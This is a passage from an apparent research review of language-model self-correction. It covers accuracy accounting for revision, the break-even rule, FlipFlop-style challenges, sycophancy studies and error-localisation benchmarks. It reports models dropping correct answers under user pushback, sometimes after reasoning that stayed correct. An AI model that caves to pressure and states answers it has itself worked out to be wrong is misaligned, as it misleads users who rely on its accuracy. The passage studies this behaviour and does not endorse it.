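Recognising a right answer can help only if the model produces one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the GSM8K experiments, build their theory around this condition in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that self-improvement cannot create information the model lacks, but they see it as a computational gain because it makes hidden knowledge easier to reach.

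The process is called sharpening, which means any procedure that shifts a model towards the answers it scores most highly itself. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to a whole answer. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, four endings are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. After B, one ending has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next token starts with A and therefore misses the most probable answer, which starts with B.

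Computing the probability of a given answer takes only multiplication, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Huang, Block and colleagues approximated the search by drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one. Across six tasks and seven models, this method often scored higher than choosing the most probable token at each step.

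Sharpening depends on two conditions. First, the answers to which the model gives higher probability must be more likely to be correct, as they were for the mathematics problems studied. Where a misconception is common, it may be the most probable answer, and sharpening then makes the model more consistently wrong. Second, the model must give good answers enough probability for sampling to find them, a condition known as coverage. An answer with probability 0.02 has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 samples, but one with probability 0.001 has only a 5 per cent chance.

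In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They also trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. In 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so this was not self-verification. But the result suggests that a model can store a fact that it will almost never produce, even with repeated sampling. In that case, the model can't find the right answer by reviewing its samples, because the answer isn't among them.

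### Recognising facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that whether verification helps with a fact depends on how well the model has learned it. The trivia result from Song and colleagues had suggested that verification adds nothing for facts. Davidson and colleagues also distinguish the factual gap between verification and generation from a computational gap, as in sudoku, and an aesthetic gap, in which a model can prefer better writing than it can produce.

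To control what the models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open-weight models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise a fact as correct before they could produce it, but with more training they could usually do both. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce the answer faster than the ability to recognise it. When the researchers replaced the answer to a question with a new one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. Such a model could approve the outdated answer if it happened to give it.

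Frontier models show a similar pattern with real events. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When Davidson and colleagues supplied a score, it accepted 80 per cent of the correct ones and rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect ones. It could neither recall nor verify answers about older or more obscure events, but could do both for well-covered ones.

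Those rates probably do not hold for the model's own answers. If they did, filtering would raise accuracy from 50 to 87 per cent. The experimenters supplied the wrong scores in the test, whereas a model has already judged its own wrong answers plausible, so it is likely to find them harder to reject. Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers, which may partly explain why they found almost no gap. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully improve GPT 5.4's recall or its overall accuracy as a verifier, so the gains from thinking in the other recall experiments do not carry over to every kind of fact.

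### People and models under the same protocol

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, July 2026) revived the argument from information theory and tested it by comparing models with people. In its Human–LLM Reflection Framework, people and models first answer a question. They then see the question again with an earlier answer, either their own or someone else's, and keep or change it. Both get the same instructions and no other information.

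One task, MalAlgoQA, consists of 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Each comes with a selected answer, which may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning. The participants pick the reasoning that leads to the selected answer. In another task, they read 908 film reviews and estimate the rating, from 1 to 10, that each reviewer gave. The table gives the share of correct choices on MalAlgoQA and the mean squared error of the estimated ratings, where lower is better.

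| | MalAlgoQA, first pass | MalAlgoQA, second pass | Rating error, first pass | Rating error, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.750 | 0.743 | 1.764 | 1.855 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.776 | 0.775 | 2.011 | 2.242 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.829 | 0.815 | 1.594 | 2.058 |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 | 0.787 | 1.760 | 2.021 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.948 | 0.953 | 1.786 | 1.937 |
| People (average) | 0.830 | 0.880 | 2.431 | 1.997 |

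People improved on both tasks. The models' scores barely changed on MalAlgoQA, and all five models got worse at the ratings. Two newer models did not improve on MalAlgoQA either. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2 to 83.1 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 96.8 to 96.4 per cent.

Tao and colleagues also had each model answer every question again without seeing its first answer, and repeated both procedures ten times. On MalAlgoQA, four of the five models scored about the same whether they revised or started again, and Claude did slightly worse when it revised. Tao and colleagues conclude that reflection in language models is really re-generation. They argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the truth by conditioning on its own answer without external information.

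### Impossible, or only unsuccessful here?

Their measure of information gain cannot establish that principle. They define the gain as the mutual information between the true answer and the revised one, given the question and the first answer. Mutual information is never negative, yet they report negative gains. If a model samples its second answer from only the question and the first answer, this quantity is exactly zero, however many mistakes the revision corrects.

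Tao and colleagues calculate the change in −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of ten runs that give the right answer. If that share rises from 5 in 10 to 8 in 10, the figure falls from 1 bit to 0.32, a gain of 0.68 bits. They acknowledge that this restates accuracy on a different scale and is not independent evidence. The data processing inequality does not rule out such a gain, because a model can make the right answer more probable by computing something it had not yet computed.

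The human results also count against the principle that revision without outside information cannot bring an answer closer to the truth, since that principle would apply to people too. People may have had some advantages, though. Only 10 to 15 workers covered each task, so each answered a few hundred MalAlgoQA questions and may have improved with practice, while the models' parameters stayed fixed. The published figures for agreement between workers pool revisions of their own answers with revisions of other people's. If the accuracy figures do too, part of the human gain came from seeing a second opinion.

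One result in Tao and colleagues' own table contradicts their statement that revision never did significantly better than starting afresh. On 250 questions about the order of events, Claude scored 54.8 per cent when it revised and 53.0 per cent when it started again. With ten repetitions, that difference is unlikely to be sampling noise (*p* = 0.002). The gap is only four or five questions, and another model graded the answers, so this is weak evidence that Claude can correct itself, though a single real exception would be enough to disprove a claim that self-correction is impossible.

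Another experiment suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. Tao and colleagues told the models whether each MalAlgoQA answer was right or wrong. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would correct a third of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41 per cent and Claude 37, but GPT-4o only matched random guessing. Mistral and Llama corrected just 17 per cent each, which is worse than chance even though they had received new information.

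The choice of tasks also matters. MalAlgoQA supplies the four lines of reasoning, so the model's first answer already comes from comparing them, and rechecking can do little except repeat the comparison. When the task is to rate the tone of a film review, no calculation could expose a wrong rating. The factorisation can be corrected because checking an answer is easier than finding one, but that is much less true of these two tasks.

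The instructions may also have encouraged models to change answers. Even when models revised their own answers, the prompt attributed those answers to "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues told the model to change a rating only if it could identify a specific error, it changed far fewer ratings. The ratings still got worse, but by less.

The data therefore show that revision without outside information failed on these tasks with these prompts, not that it can never work. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, it produced large gains on logic puzzles.

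## Why do models abandon correct answers, and when does that cancel the gains?

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, and its effect on accuracy depends on how many of each there are. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right. The model keeps a fraction CL of these (the retention rate) and repairs a fraction CS of the others (the repair rate). Accuracy after revision is therefore

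new accuracy = *a* × CL + (1 − *a*) × CS

Yang and colleagues derived this equation and measured both rates for 11 models, using a review prompt that just asked the question again. On GSM8K, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters began at 71.0 per cent accuracy, kept 91.7 per cent of its right answers and corrected 44.9 per cent of its wrong ones. That gives 0.710 × 0.917 + 0.290 × 0.449 = 0.781, a gain of seven points. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers, 96.8 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 93.6 to 92.1 per cent. It had so few wrong answers that correcting them added only 1.5 points, while changing right answers to wrong ones removed 3.0.

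### The break-even rule

Revision helps only if the repairs, (1 − *a*) × CS, exceed the losses, *a* × (1 − CL). Rearranging gives

CS / (1 − CL) > *a* / (1 − *a*)

Self-correction raises accuracy only if the model's chance of repairing a wrong answer, divided by its chance of spoiling a right one, exceeds the odds that its first answer is right. A model that is right half the time needs a ratio above 1, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time needs a ratio above 4. GPT-4 began at 95.5 per cent on GSM8K in the runs by Huang and colleagues, so it had to be about 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to keep the same accuracy.

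The table applies the rule to four of the models that Yang and colleagues tested on GSM8K. The first four numeric columns are percentages, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model | First accuracy | After revision | Retention rate | Repair rate | Ratio achieved | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 78.1 | 91.7 | 44.9 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 33.8 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
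| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 92.1 | 96.8 | 23.9 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.7 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 7.5 | about 75 | 22.3 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo achieved nearly the same ratio, but only GPT-3.5 gained accuracy, because its starting accuracy was lower. Qwen corrected the smallest share of its errors but still gained slightly because it almost never abandoned a correct answer. The rule also explains how DeepSeek V3.1 could gain on Humanity's Last Exam while abandoning most of its correct answers. Its starting accuracy was so low that it needed a ratio of only 0.16.

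The equation is exact for a single round because it is just a count of outcomes. It can be used to predict results on a new task only if the rates carry over, and they often don't. For example, Llama 3 8B corrected 44.9 per cent of its errors on GSM8K but 13.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

### Where repeated review ends up

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the equation to many rounds. If both rates stay the same in every round, accuracy after round *t* is

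*a*ₜ = (CL − CS) × *a*ₜ₋₁ + CS

Accuracy stops changing when *a*ₜ equals *a*ₜ₋₁. Solving for that value gives the limit:

*a*\* = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

Subtracting *a*\* from both sides of the round-by-round equation shows how accuracy gets there:

*a*ₜ − *a*\* = (CL − CS) × (*a*ₜ₋₁ − *a*\*)

Each round of review multiplies the gap between a model's accuracy and its limit by CL − CS. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the limit is 84.4 per cent and the multiplier is 0.47, so accuracy should rise from 71.0 per cent to 78.1, 81.5 and then 83.0 per cent over three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's limit is 88.2 per cent, so further reviews should keep lowering its accuracy towards that level.

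The limit does not depend on starting accuracy, so the advantage of a better first answer fades over enough rounds of review. The limit is also the break-even point, since *a*\* / (1 − *a*\*) equals CS / (1 − CL). Revision helps when accuracy is below the limit and hurts when it is above. Using oracle labels to protect correct answers sets CL to 1, which raises the limit to 100 per cent for any model that sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

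All of this assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round. That is reasonable for a single question if the model sees only its latest answer, as in these experiments, because nothing then distinguishes the fifth review from the first. It may not hold in an ordinary chat, which keeps the whole history in the context. The assumption is even stronger for a set of questions. For example, if review always repairs half of the wrong answers and never repairs the other half, the repair rate is 50 per cent in the first round and zero in the second.

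Even so, the calculated curves closely matched the measured ones over five rounds in tests with eight models and eight datasets. When Yang and colleagues varied the starting accuracy, it still converged to the same final level. They accept that the real process may be much more complex. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses equivalent rates to audit other steps in which a model reworks an answer. It credits Liu and Meng (2026) with independently building a similar model of repeated revision.

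### Claude Haiku 4.5 on two tasks

The outcome counts published by Stav and colleagues include two cases at opposite ends of the rule, both with Claude Haiku 4.5. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, it first answered 35.0 per cent of the questions correctly. Review kept 21.75 points of this and spoiled 13.25, while repairing 12.75 of the 65.0 points that were wrong:

CL = 21.75 / 35.0 = 0.62

CS = 12.75 / 65.0 = 0.20

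The ratio was 0.52, below the 0.54 needed to maintain accuracy, so accuracy slipped to 34.5 per cent. If the rates held, further rounds would bring accuracy close to its limit of 34.1 per cent, while about a quarter of the questions would switch between right and wrong each round.

The other task was satisfiability, in which the model has to assign true or false to variables so that every clause of a formula holds. Haiku began at 75.6 per cent accuracy. It kept all its right answers, so CL was 1.0. Wrong answers made up 24.4 percentage points, and it corrected 17.9 of them, so CS was about 0.74. Accuracy rose to 93.6 per cent. Because no right answers were lost, every correction raised accuracy, and the calculated limit is 100 per cent.

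That limit is uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 234 puzzles, of which Haiku first solved 177. Haiku lost none of those 177 correct answers, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent, which would lower the limit to about 98 per cent. The 15 puzzles it failed to repair may also be harder than the 42 it did repair, in which case a second review would fix a smaller share.

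### "Are you sure?"

The equations take the loss of correct answers as given. The best-known demonstration of it is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), which tested ten models on classification questions from seven tasks and challenged every answer, right or wrong. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 points. GPT-4 lost 6.4 points and Claude 1.3 lost 35.1. These models are several generations old, but the experiment's comparison of differently worded challenges is still useful.

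| Challenge | Answers changed | Right answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) | Replies with an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5% | 21.4% | −7.2 | 19.9% |
| "Are you sure?" | 27.3% | 24.8% | −8.1 | 23.0% |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3% | 54.4% | −22.9 | 45.7% |
| The same doubt, from a user with a Ph.D. in linguistics | 47.0% | 43.9% | −17.9 | 58.2% |
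| "My teacher told me this answer is wrong. Are you sure?" | 54.4% | 52.2% | −22.8 | 70.3% |

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) attributes the 46 per cent rate of changed answers to the bare question, but that rate is the average over all five challenges. The bare question changed 27 per cent of answers, and challenges that stated disagreement changed roughly twice as many. Laban and colleagues interpret their results as confirming that an authoritative persona is persuasive, but in their data, adding the Ph.D. persona to a plain "I don't think so" produced more apologies and fewer changed answers.

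*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on more recent models, with 3,270 yes/no questions and the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The figures below are percentages, and the repair rates are calculated from the paper's accuracies and loss rates.

| Model | First accuracy | After review | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
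|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 28.5 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 |

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models had some ability to tell them apart, but none was selective enough to break even. GPT-4o was 2.6 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and it needed a ratio of 5.3 to break even. DeepSeek R1 came closest, with a ratio of 2.9 when it needed 3.9. Llama 3.1 was almost as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

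These results date from before mid-February 2025. Zhang and colleagues later tried a few questions by hand on an updated GPT-4o and found that it changed its answers less often, so loss rates can differ between versions of a model. But *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual questions in conversation, reports that models still abandon correct answers when challenged, even if the challenge offers no alternative. It also reports that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrects wrong answers. When review corrects almost no wrong answers, even a small loss rate lowers overall accuracy.

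### A fresh random draw

A model may change its answer simply because its outputs are sampled, and researchers have to rule this out before they can test other explanations. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and on review simply answers it afresh. It goes from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and from wrong to right with the same probability, so answering afresh changes some answers but doesn't lower accuracy on average.

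Haiku's results on BBEH look much like this, with 13.25 points lost and 12.75 gained, but sampling was not the cause because those runs were at temperature zero. Laban and colleagues also had their models choose the most probable token at every step, and accuracy still fell sharply.

In another result from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reversed its answers in response to the prompt, at a rate that is hard to explain by chance. They asked the models to reconsider yes/no answers over ten rounds, and GPT-3.5 changed 81.3 per cent of its answers more than six times. If it had tossed a fair coin each round, it would have changed about 17 per cent of them that often.

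Randomness in the verdict does more harm than randomness in the answer. If most first answers are right, a model that randomly decides that some of them are wrong, and then replaces them, will lose more than it gains. Liu and colleagues worked out how temperature affects this. If a model gives the verdict "correct" with probability *q* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* the probability is

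*q*^(1/*T*) / (*q*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *q*)^(1/*T*))

With *q* = 0.8, the model rejects one in five right answers at temperature 1, about one in seventeen at 0.5, and none at 0. Researchers tested this by fixing the first answers and raising the temperature only for the review. GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy as the temperature rose, while GPT-4 hardly changed. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 usually giving its verdict before its reasons, whereas GPT-4 gave its reasons first, which left the verdict little room to vary.

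A challenge may also make the model's next answer more random. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model is choosing among. It was higher when a model acting as an agent received hostile or meaningless feedback than when the feedback reported normal progress. So a model can be sampling a new answer and reacting to the challenge at the same time.

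Experiments that challenge a model's answers need a control in which the model answers again without pressure. Otherwise, the flip rate includes answers that would have changed anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some recent studies lack this control and others include it but leave the model's own answer out of the context.

### A request that implies a mistake

People rarely ask "Are you sure?" about an answer they have no reason to doubt, so a model could reasonably learn to treat the question as evidence of an error. But the question would have to be very strong evidence to justify changing the answer. Suppose users ask it after 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. The question then cuts the odds that the answer is right by a factor of six. For a model that is right 95.5 per cent of the time, the odds fall from about 21:1 to 3.5:1, which is still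 a 78 per cent chance of being right. In the experiments, the challenge followed every answer, so it gave the model no information about whether the answer was wrong.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared how models revise their answers with how Bayes' rule says they should. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were overconfident in answers they had chosen, which made them slow to change their minds. But they also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, in a way that Bayes' rule does not allow, so objections could sway them too easily despite their initial overconfidence.

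Zhang and colleagues compared how "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." affect a model's internal states. They used a tuned lens, which translates the internal state at each layer into the most likely answer at that point. In Llama 3 8B, the two prompts had almost the same effect from layer to layer, with a divergence of 0.0186 between their curves, where zero means identical. This is good evidence that an apparently neutral question can work like a denial, at least in a small model. They could not run the test on ChatGPT because its internal states are not public.

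A transcript from Liu and colleagues shows how ordinary self-review prompts can imply that an answer is wrong. A model had correctly answered that one finds a snake in tall grass in a field, rather than in a tropical forest. When told to find problems, it wrote that snakes live in other places too but that "field" was still right. The last prompt told it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, which assumed that there were some, and the model switched to the forest.

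Asking a model to do better on a multi-step task can make it fail where it had already succeeded. Zhang and colleagues had models carry out household chores in a text-based simulation, and removed any statement that the model had failed from the review prompt. GPT-4o's success rate still fell from 35.1 to 14.2 per cent. In one run, a model had succeeded by carrying two pillows to a sofa one at a time. On its second attempt, it tried to pick up both at once for efficiency, which the simulation forbids. Other failures occurred because the review prompts were long, and models did not reproduce the exact form of a command given earlier in the text.

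Laban and colleagues suggest that models may learn to change their answers whenever someone objects because the challenges in training data mostly follow wrong answers. They trained Mistral 7B on artificial conversations in which half of the challenges followed right answers. The best version lost 3.8 points under challenge instead of 9.5, which fits the hypothesis but leaves part of the effect unexplained.

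### Deference to the user

A model may also abandon a correct answer without concluding that it was wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. It is hard to distinguish from cases where the model takes an objection as a sign that it made a mistake, because the model changes its answer after the objection either way. *Certainty robustness* (2026) combines the two, describing a sycophantic habit in which models infer from a challenge that they have made an error.

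The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help show whether a challenge convinced the model or the model just gave in. If it was convinced, its reasoning should change along with its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models that reason before answering over eight turns of hostile pushback. Among the models that were strong at reasoning, the most common failure was a wrong final answer after a chain of thought that stayed correct from the first turn to the last. The paper calls this "unfaithful capitulation" and uses "faithful collapse" for cases where the reasoning goes wrong too.

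That is the clearest evidence for deference, since the model worked out the right answer again but did not give it. But written reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes, and eight hostile turns are a much harsher test than a single request to check its answer.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models faced 11 wordings of a challenge on 1,000 MMLU questions each, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." They agreed with the challenge more often when the wording was more aggressive. An angrier tone adds no evidence about the answer, so the models seem to be deferring, although the aggressive prompts also asserted more firmly that the answer was wrong.

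*Not One Belief* finds that for short factual answers, almost all of the persuasive effect comes from the answer a user proposes, and very little from expressing disagreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* points out that each existing benchmark fixes the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether it names an answer. The benchmarks' flip rates are therefore not directly comparable, and we cannot tell from a single rate why the answers changed.

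### What a neutral prompt changes

If models abandon correct answers because the review prompt implies a mistake, changing the prompt alone should change the retention rate. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. Asking the question again gave a retention rate of 91.7 per cent and a repair rate of 44.9 per cent. A prompt that encouraged the model to look for errors raised repair to 47.9 per cent but lowered retention to 77.7 per cent. By the accounting equation, that turns a seven-point gain in accuracy into a two-point loss. A prompt that encouraged confidence raised retention to 93.5 per cent but lowered repair to 32.9 per cent.

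Changing the prompt's wording therefore mostly raises one rate while lowering the other. Yang and colleagues found the same when they put worked examples in the prompt. After seeing examples of a model keeping a right answer, models kept a larger share of their right answers but fixed a smaller share of their wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues almost eliminated the losses on CommonSenseQA by changing the prompt's wording, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Averaged over their benchmarks, the "find problems" wording lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 12 points, while Mistral 7B's score rose slightly with every wording. They suspect that training on human preferences makes models more sensitive to criticism, but they did not test this.

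Repeating the question also helps. Zhang and colleagues deleted parts of the input one at a time and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. The original question usually had the most influence when a model kept its right answer, while the request to review its answer usually had the most when the model abandoned it. The researchers therefore repeated the question after the request. The share of right answers that GPT-4o changed to wrong ones fell from 11.3 to 6.0 per cent, and its loss of accuracy fell from 4.9 points to 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B still changed 52.8 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones.

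Models can lose accuracy even when nobody challenges their answers. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) avoided follow-up questions because these can hint that the previous answer was wrong. Instead, GPT-3.5 gave four independent answers to each question, criticised each separately, and then wrote a final answer with all four answers and critiques in view. Li, Yang and Ettinger checked 1,000 HotpotQA answers by hand. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent for a single answer and 80.8 when the model saw its four answers without critiques. Adding the critiques lowered it to 76.2. The same procedure improved answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

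The difference fits the break-even rule, because the harm on HotpotQA was concentrated in questions the model usually got right. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct candidate answers by mixing in wrong answers the model had given to slightly altered questions. Critiques stopped helping once about 20 per cent of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30 per cent on medium ones and 50 per cent on hard ones. These thresholds are rough because many of the wrong answers were artificial, and they come from an old model, GPT-3.5. Yang's 2026 dissertation reprints the study with the same figures.

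Applying the rule requires an estimate of how often the model is right, which nobody has for a new question. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for one, with poor results. They suggest instead sampling several answers and not revising the answer if the samples agree.

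## Which step fails: noticing an error, locating it or repairing it?

When an answer is still wrong after review, the model may have failed to notice the mistake, locate it or repair it. The repair rate does not distinguish between these failures, so researchers do part of the task for the model and test whether it can do the rest.

### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues built a test set called BIG-Bench Mistake from 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model. The solutions cover five simple tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four tasks, at least three people looked for the first mistake in each solution. They had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions.

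Five models then had to name the first wrong step or state that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9 per cent correct overall when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2, the only model checking its own work, stayed below 25 per cent, but this does not establish whether models overlook their own mistakes more often than those of others.

Checking more thoroughly caught more mistakes but also raised more false alarms. When GPT-4 checked a whole bracket solution at once, it recognised 98 per cent of the flawless ones and located the mistake in only 7 per cent of the flawed ones. When it reasoned about every step in turn, the figures were 14 and 44 per cent. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional judgement gives the model another chance to report a mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good steps, a flawless five-step solution passes 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵),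 but a flawless 24-step solution, about the average length for brackets, passes only 29 per cent.

Newer models do much better on easy material. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In a single reading, it located 81 per cent of the first errors and accepted 79 per cent of the flawless solutions. On medical reasoning, it located 45 per cent of the first errors and accepted 33 per cent of the flawless solutions. No other combination of model and method in the study located more of the medical errors.

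Wang and colleagues argue that the first step that looks wrong often comes after the real mistake. An early misdiagnosis can sound plausible, and later steps can be consistent with it until something doesn't fit. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) offers a similar explanation for its results on tool-using agents, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6 per cent of the agents' steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8 per cent of cases. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) reports that models working on visual puzzles can tell that a solution contains an error but sometimes blame the step that applies a faulty rule instead of the step that derived it.

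### Repair from a known location

To test repair separately, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake. A program deleted the faulty step and everything after it, had the model sample that step again up to eight times until it differed from the original, and then let the model finish the solution. As a control, the program did the same from a randomly chosen step.

PaLM 2 corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of its wrong answers, depending on the task, when given the true location of the mistake, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when given a random location. The true location therefore about doubled the repairs on most tasks, which is good evidence that finding the mistake was an obstacle. Tyen and colleagues describe the model's ability to correct as robust, which seems too strong because more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even with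 the true location. However, the procedure allowed only one restart per solution, and more restarts would presumably have repaired more.

The label reveals both that there is a mistake and where it is, so the experiment can't show whether noticing or locating was harder. Because the program deletes the mistake, the model never has to understand it, and the experiment leaves open whether it could. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that continuing from a correct beginning takes only the abilities that the model used for its first attempt.

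*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that separates noticing an error from locating it. GPT-4o-mini got back wrong solutions to competition problems from MATH-500 and had up to three attempts to correct each one. It corrected 16.9 per cent when told only that the solution was wrong, and 20.3 per cent when the prompt also marked the exact faulty passages. The marks helped more on the first attempt, raising the rate from 8.5 to 14.4 per cent. But even with the marks, about four fifths of the problems remained unsolved, so on these problems repair was the main obstacle.

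### An outside checker in place of the model's verdict

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses puzzles for which a short program can check any proposed solution. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that restacks blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the familiar words disguised.

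GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again until it approved its own answer or reached 15 rounds. All figures in the table are percentages. The first two columns of figures give its accuracy on 100 problems per task, and the last two give the error rates of its verdicts on a larger collection of proposed solutions.

| Task | Single answer | With self-critique | Wrong solutions approved | Valid solutions rejected |
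|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 10.4 | 20.7 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 6.5 | 95.8 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 18.6 | 15.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.1 |

GPT-4 judged graph colourings correctly 72.4 per cent of the time. Rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4 per cent, because 382 of the 500 were wrong. GPT-4 rejected nearly all the valid colourings, often citing links that did not exist in the graph, and the self-correction loop then continued to later, worse attempts.

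Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld, where both error rates were below 20 per cent. There it also beat a majority vote among 15 answers, which scored 42 per cent. The remaining weakness was that the model sometimes approved a faulty plan, which ended the loop. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a forerunner of the study, had already attributed the gap between 55 per cent with self-critique and 88 per cent with an external checker to such false approvals.

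Stechly and colleagues next replaced GPT-4's verdict with the program's and varied how much feedback the program gave GPT-4. In the last two columns below, GPT-4 received no feedback. The program repeated the original question until GPT-4 gave a valid solution or ran out of tries.

| Task | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | Asked afresh, 15 tries | Asked afresh, 25 tries |
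|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique matters little and that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. The results in the table support this for three of the tasks. In graph colouring, giving the model a full list of errors worked slightly worse than telling it only that its answer was wrong, and asking afresh worked better than either. Blocksworld is an exception. Naming the first impossible move raised accuracy from 60 to 87 per cent, a difference far too large to be chance with 100 problems, while 25 fresh tries reached only 72 per cent. A precise critique can evidently help when the model can act on it.

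GPT-4's verdicts might have been poor because of how it checked, not because it lacked the ability. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro go through a plan move by move, state what each move requires, check whether the requirement holds, and write down the resulting position. In Blocksworld this raised accuracy from 49.8 to 85.5 per cent without outside help. An external checker would have raised it to 91.5 per cent.

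The benefit of self-critique depended on the checking instructions. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, the full checking prompt raised accuracy from 55.7 to 79.5 per cent. A prompt to reason about the plan, without the puzzle's rules or the move-by-move procedure, raised it only from 56.1 to 57.5. Both cases used the same planning prompt, with 16 solved examples, so better planning can't explain the difference. In Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique reached 35.2 per cent and a perfect checker only 37.3. The model's verdicts were already good enough there, but it couldn't produce better plans.

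### Do stronger models make deeper mistakes?

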